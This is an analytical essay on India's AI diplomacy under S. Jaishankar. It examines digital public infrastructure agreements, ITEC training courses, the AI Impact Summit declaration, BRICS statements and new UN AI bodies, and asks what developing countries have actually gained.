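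Frontier models pose a problem for this reading. In the same General Debate, the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, asked countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models. Such requirements would limit what a country may build on its own territory, which Jaishankar says each nation should decide for itself. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, gave the reason for accepting a limit when he said that national laws alone cannot regulate a technology that crosses every border. Jaishankar has not said whether national choice or common requirements should take priority.

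India's nuclear history suggests that the answer would depend on how the rule treats latecomers. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to give up such weapons. India could see a safety threshold that American and Chinese companies had already passed as similarly discriminatory. Jaishankar has not made this comparison for AI, but it helps explain why he cares who is present when governments draft the rule.

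He also did not say what the right obliges other countries to do. If they need only refrain from interfering, they give up nothing and Belize gains very little, since it could not train a large model anyway. An obligation to sell the necessary chips would be far more demanding. In the same speech he complained that "market denial" undermines the Global South's right to industrialise, which suggests the stronger obligation. On AI, however, he offered partnership with India and made no explicit claim on the countries that export chips.

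Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, was blunter about dependence. He wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", Prokerala reported, and warned against leaving them to host data centres while others make the decisions about AI. A country in that position might have every freedom Jaishankar described and still have no influence over the models running in its data centres.

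### Is the technology concentrated or spreading?

Jaishankar has argued for years that a few players hold too much of the world's technology. The official outline of the AI Impact Summit, published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, applies this argument to AI, stating that concentration holds back systems suited to local societies, cultures and languages. In December 2026, however, Jaishankar described technology as moving beyond anyone's control. Governments and a small circle of institutions, he said, had controlled the great breakthroughs of the past in nuclear science and space. "There's no Alamogordo moment, there's no Sputnik moment," he said of the present, referring to the first atomic test and the first satellite. He described today's technology as commercial and widely available, with open-source work speeding its spread.

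Both descriptions can be true, because they apply to different parts of AI. Access to models is spreading. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, adjust it to a local language and run it without asking permission. But chips and computing power remain concentrated. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced processors, which only a few companies can design or manufacture, and those companies' home governments can stop exports. Patent ownership appears concentrated too. Wadephul told the General Assembly that companies in just two countries hold most of the world's AI patents.

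As the Houthi example shows, a group with modest resources can use AI that others made to become more dangerous. But it cannot produce the next generation of models or stop a developer from keeping them private. A health ministry in a poor country that builds a service on a free model faces the same limits. Jaishankar's December argument therefore holds for the use of AI, including in war, but applies much less to control over its development. He does not draw this distinction in the press accounts.

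He had already spoken favourably of the loss of central control in his *Keynote address by EAM Dr. S Jaishankar at the Jeju Forum* (2026), given in South Korea that June, where he said that a fragmented world means "less dominance, more space and greater democratization". The gain is less certain for AI. As models spread, developing countries have more to work with, but so do armed groups and criminals, and no single government can contain the result. That strengthens the case for common rules, because each nation is less able to manage AI through its own choices at home.

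He favours alliances as India's approach to chips. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) reports that he told the December summit AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial. Two days later, Hindustan Times' editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) judged that India's best option was to become a dependable supplier and work with trusted nations leading frontier technology. It discussed this in the context of India's ties with the Quad, which also includes the United States, Japan and Australia, and with Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains.

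*India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) describes the same combination in February, when India promoted access and Global South inclusion while deepening its supply-chain partnerships. India's market and engineers can make it useful to such partners. Most of the governments that met in New York in September lack these advantages, and the spread of open models does not guarantee them a supply of chips.

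## Have developing countries gained access, skills or influence?

Developing countries have gained some access to Indian digital systems and a regular supply of short training courses. They have gained much less influence over AI. The summit text that many of them signed in 2026 is voluntary, and the UN's two new AI bodies can only advise or discuss. Jaishankar's ministry runs the training and helps arrange the agreements on digital public infrastructure (DPI). Most of the other gains came from Modi, the electronics ministry or the UN.

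### Agreements, pilots and money

Modi told the August 2024 summit that India had agreements to share India Stack with 12 countries of the Global South (PM India website). By February 2026, the electronics ministry counted 23 countries with agreements on India Stack or DPI in general, including Sierra Leone, Suriname, Papua New Guinea and Colombia (MeitY, *India has signed MoU / agreements with 23 countries*). Many of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record that two governments intend to cooperate but rarely oblige either to build anything.

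Working systems are much harder to count than signed agreements. In July 2026 a senior official in Jaishankar's ministry said that 25 countries were running pilots, according to Open Source For You's *MeitY, MEA Drive Global Rollout As 25 Nations Pilot India’s DPI*. Biometric Update's *India’s DPI export strategy evolves beyond identity and payments to AI* gives the same figure, up from 23 earlier in the year. The earlier figure matches the number of signed agreements, so officials may be counting signatures as pilots. The article's early examples include France Connect, Singapore's Singpass and Australia's Digital ID System, which those governments built for their own citizens. The figure of 25 is therefore weak evidence that Indian systems are in use in poorer countries.

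A visit in the late summer of 2026 is better documented. Officials from Ethiopia, Malawi, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Zambia spent two weeks studying DPI in New Delhi, Pune and Bengaluru, according to UNDP (2026), the UN's development agency. They met the bodies that run Aadhaar and UPI, and Jaishankar's ministry was also on the programme. UNDP organised the trip itself, as part of a scheme for Africa, where it says 500 million people have no verifiable digital identity.

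India has promised little money. At the August 2024 summit, Modi said it would put an initial $25 million into a Social Impact Fund to speed up DPI in the Global South. He had already committed the same sum at an online meeting of G20 leaders in November 2023, according to Biometric Update's *India launches $25M fund and global repository to spur DPI implementation*, and nine months later he still described the payment as a future one. The pledge is about 4 per cent of India's bilateral development cooperation in the fiscal year 2024/25, which the OECD estimates at $588 million, down from $708 million the year before. Split among the 12 partners of 2024, it would be roughly $2 million each, which might pay for designing a national identity system but not for building one.

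### Less dependence, or a new supplier?

The electronics ministry describes the agreements as mainly for "replication and adoption" of India's platforms. A country that copies a platform but hires an Indian company to run it still depends on a foreign supplier. Protean eGov Technologies, which handles tax identity numbers and pension records in India, is one Indian company that would like such work. Biometric Update reported that the firm's head presented it at a 2026 DPI conference as a way to take the Indian model abroad.

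S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry told the same conference that India needs its own AI partly because of "kill switches", meaning a foreign supplier's power to turn a system off. A finance minister whose country moves its payments onto an Indian platform has the same reason to worry about India. Open-source technology, which India says it will support, would reduce this risk because a country can inspect and maintain it without permission. Buyers also have alternatives, since UNDP works on DPI with Brazil, Estonia, Norway, Singapore and South Africa as well, and a government that can compare several models can more easily refuse bad terms.

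AI is a harder test. In December 2025 an Indian minister of state told a UN meeting that the lessons of DPI would help correct unequal access to "compute, data, talent, and capital", according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Hon'ble Minister of State's Speech on "From Action to Impact"* (2025). Experience with DPI does help a government use AI, because officials can add AI to public services that already have users, records and a way to reach people. Krishnan described a farmers' service, AgriStack, that is moving from typing to speech. A street vendor's record of digital payments can support a loan application. Bhashini, a state-backed language service, lets people file a complaint by talking to their phone, and it recently agreed to its first foreign project, with Nepal.

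Building a large AI model takes far more computing power than running a payment system, which passes short messages between banks. Construction alone costs at least $5–6 million per megawatt of data-centre capacity in the Asia-Pacific region, according to industry estimates in a South Centre brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). In Africa it can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the world average. At the Asia-Pacific price, India's entire $25 million would build four or five megawatts, not including the AI chips. Teaching a model to speak Wolof or Quechua also takes large collections of text and recorded speech, and payment records are of little use for this.

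### What the training covers

The minister of state also said, "Capacity cannot be imported; it must be built locally." India comes closest to meeting that standard by training foreign officials, which is also the work that the evidence ties most directly to Jaishankar's ministry. The ministry's Indian Technical and Economic Cooperation programme (ITEC) has trained more than 225,000 officials from over 160 countries, according to the Embassy of India, Vilnius' *About ITEC*, and offers nearly 10,000 fully funded places in India a year. The programme includes defence courses, and because it dates from 1964, Jaishankar inherited most of that record.

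The *List of New, Emerging and Strategic Technology Related Courses*, drawn up by the Ministry of External Affairs' technology division, has 21 ITEC courses between June and December 2026. Seven of them have AI or machine learning in the title. Subjects include public administration, government finance and making multimedia content. One course is in Spanish, and another, on AI in the workplace, is for women.

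Each of the seven courses lasts about two weeks. The list is illustrative, so there may be others, but if each class took 30 people, these seven would train 210, fewer than two for each country that attended India's first summit. In two weeks an official can learn what the technology can do and how to question a vendor properly, but not how to build or audit a model. The ministry also lists AI programmes of six months to a year at Indian institutes, and marks most of them as paid.

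None of the 21 titles mentions AI regulation, safety testing or technical standards, although Jaishankar's central claim is that developing countries should help write the rules. A course on how governments test AI models or how standards committees work would cost no more than one on multimedia content and serve that aim far better.

Dakshin, a centre for the Global South that India launched in November 2023, could fill the gap. Modi said in August 2024 that it was working on capacity building, skills and knowledge sharing, but did not say how many people it had trained. He also mentioned a forum for young diplomats from the Global South, who may one day take part in AI negotiations.

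### The AI Impact Summit declaration

The governments that endorsed the AI Impact Summit declaration took on no obligations. In the text published by the Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they recognise that cheaper and wider access to AI resources is critical if all countries are to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". To that end, they "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the same weak wording G20 leaders used for India's One Future Alliance. The charter is "voluntary and non-binding", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short document.

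The other initiatives include a collection of AI projects for countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions, and the Trusted AI Commons, which is a shared set of safety tools and benchmarks. A small regulator could save money by using shared tools instead of building its own. But no government promised chips, computing time or funds. Neither the declaration nor the G20's paragraph on AI mentions developing countries as a group, and the word "governance" does not appear in the declaration.

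India did persuade an unusual range of governments to sign. The signatories are 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They include China, Russia, the United States and Britain. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* notes that the United States and Britain had refused to sign at the previous summit, in Paris in 2025. The lack of obligations probably made it easier for rival powers to agree.

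Only twelve African states endorsed the declaration, although 47 had joined India's online summit in January 2023. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list, while all 27 EU members are. Their absence does not necessarily mean they refused to sign. The total was 86 countries when Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) appeared that February, and a few more signed later. Foreign ministries normally pursue late signatures, so Jaishankar's officials were probably involved.

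Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, doubts that the summit can change who makes decisions about AI. It called the declaration's governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". It complained that the governments adopted the language of democratising AI without explaining how poorer countries would obtain infrastructure, computing power or capital. It also regretted that middle powers had not formed a new coalition in New Delhi like the one some of them formed in Paris around AI's environmental impact.

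Narayanan and Danish view the summit more favourably. In a brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, they argue that the summit showed how the AI agenda can centre on the needs of such countries. The views are theirs, not the organisation's. More than a hundred countries and international organisations sent delegations, and the UN used the occasion to consult on its own AI talks, so officials from poorer states who were already in New Delhi could take part. They say the declaration names priorities that the UN can later develop.

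The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Danish concede that most countries of the Global South still have little influence over how AI develops, and they want more than symbolic results. They value the agenda, and an agenda matters if a body with money or authority takes it up. No such body has yet taken up the largest proposal made in New Delhi, a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the fund, and in July 2026 the South Centre was still asking governments to set it up.

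At the summit, AI companies promised to share insights into how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Better testing could matter a great deal to people whose languages current tests neglect. The companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process, so the follow-up to a promise made for the Global South may take place through a group of rich countries.

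### BRICS and the United Nations

Jaishankar's ministry had a clearer role in BRICS, which India chaired in 2026. *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) reports that when the foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May, divisions over the war in Iran prevented a joint statement, so India issued a chair's statement instead. It calls for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

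In September the BRICS leaders agreed on a declaration. Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* that they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development for all. The text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) also commits them to greater participation by developing countries in global decision-making, though that passage concerns international institutions generally.

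It was Modi who told the summit that countries should take part equally in setting rules for AI and other critical technologies, and that the Global South should be a "rule shaper", according to The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026). He also said that the Global South stood in the front row of crises and the back row of decisions, an image Jaishankar used in New York ten days later.

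Jaishankar's claim at the General Assembly that each nation may shape its own AI also had a precedent. In July 2025, BRICS leaders signed a statement on AI governance recognizing the right of all countries to develop and use the technology, as D'Auria reported for BRICS Brasil, the website of Brazil's BRICS presidency that year.

The UN offers developing countries a more regular process than a summit that changes host each year. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa of the Philippines and Yoshua Bengio of Canada. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so Ressa's seat gives the Philippine government no vote. The panel reviews research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It could still have influence if governments come to rely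 on its findings, much as the UN's climate panel does. It would at least give a health ministry without AI specialists an assessment that no company had paid for.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is for governments and other interested parties, and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, identifying the topics and writing a summary afterwards. This role gave El Salvador, a small developing country, some control over the agenda but no power to impose rules. In January the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had raised concerns about the lack of infrastructure, connectivity and skills. The chairs then proposed "bridging AI divides" as one of four groups of themes, alongside safety, human rights and AI's wider effects.

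At the Geneva meeting, the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called on governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource and to make technology transfer mandatory. It also called for developing countries to have a substantive role in setting standards and deciding how to evaluate models, and warned that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion". These demands go well beyond anything Jaishankar has asked for on AI.

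Attendance is a more basic obstacle. The first two Dialogues are in Geneva and New York, where visas and travel costs keep some delegations small. Narayanan and Danish propose holding the third in the Global South and cite New Delhi as proof that this can work. India could offer to host it, which would be an inexpensive way for Jaishankar to make the summit a lasting gain for the countries he speaks about.

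### Can India speak for the Global South?

Mohan Kumar, an Indian academic, thinks so. He argues in *Authentic voice of global south* that the turnout at the August 2024 summit shows its popularity. The turnout does show that governments find the meetings worth joining. It is weaker evidence that they want India to represent them, since a minister can attend an online session without endorsing what the host says afterwards.

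India appears to have invited neither China nor Pakistan to its summits. It had reason to exclude both, having fought wars with each. China is also an odd fit for a group that complains of exclusion, because it has the world's second-largest economy and a permanent seat on the Security Council. Pakistan's absence is harder to explain by poor fit, because it is a lower-middle-income country with a colonial past, which is how Jaishankar defines the group. The G77 has a better formal claim to speak for developing countries. Its members, including India and Pakistan, negotiate common positions, while India's August 2024 summit ended with a summary written by the chair.

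China competes with India for developing countries' support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity building, with more than 140 co-sponsors, and a year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Chinese companies can also supply much of what India lacks, including network equipment and AI models that anyone may download. India's advantages are its experience of running low-cost digital services for a poor population and terms it presents as less burdensome. Modi promised in August 2024 not to burden needy countries with debt, which The Tribune's *In helping countries of Global South, will not put needy under debt* interpreted as criticism of Chinese lending.

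Both offers carry a risk of dependence, and the larger one probably carries more, because networks and data centres are harder to replace than training courses. Developing countries can accept both. Zambia co-chairs a UN group of friends on AI capacity building with China, and it also sent officials on the 2026 study visit to India. It has not endorsed the AI Impact Summit declaration.
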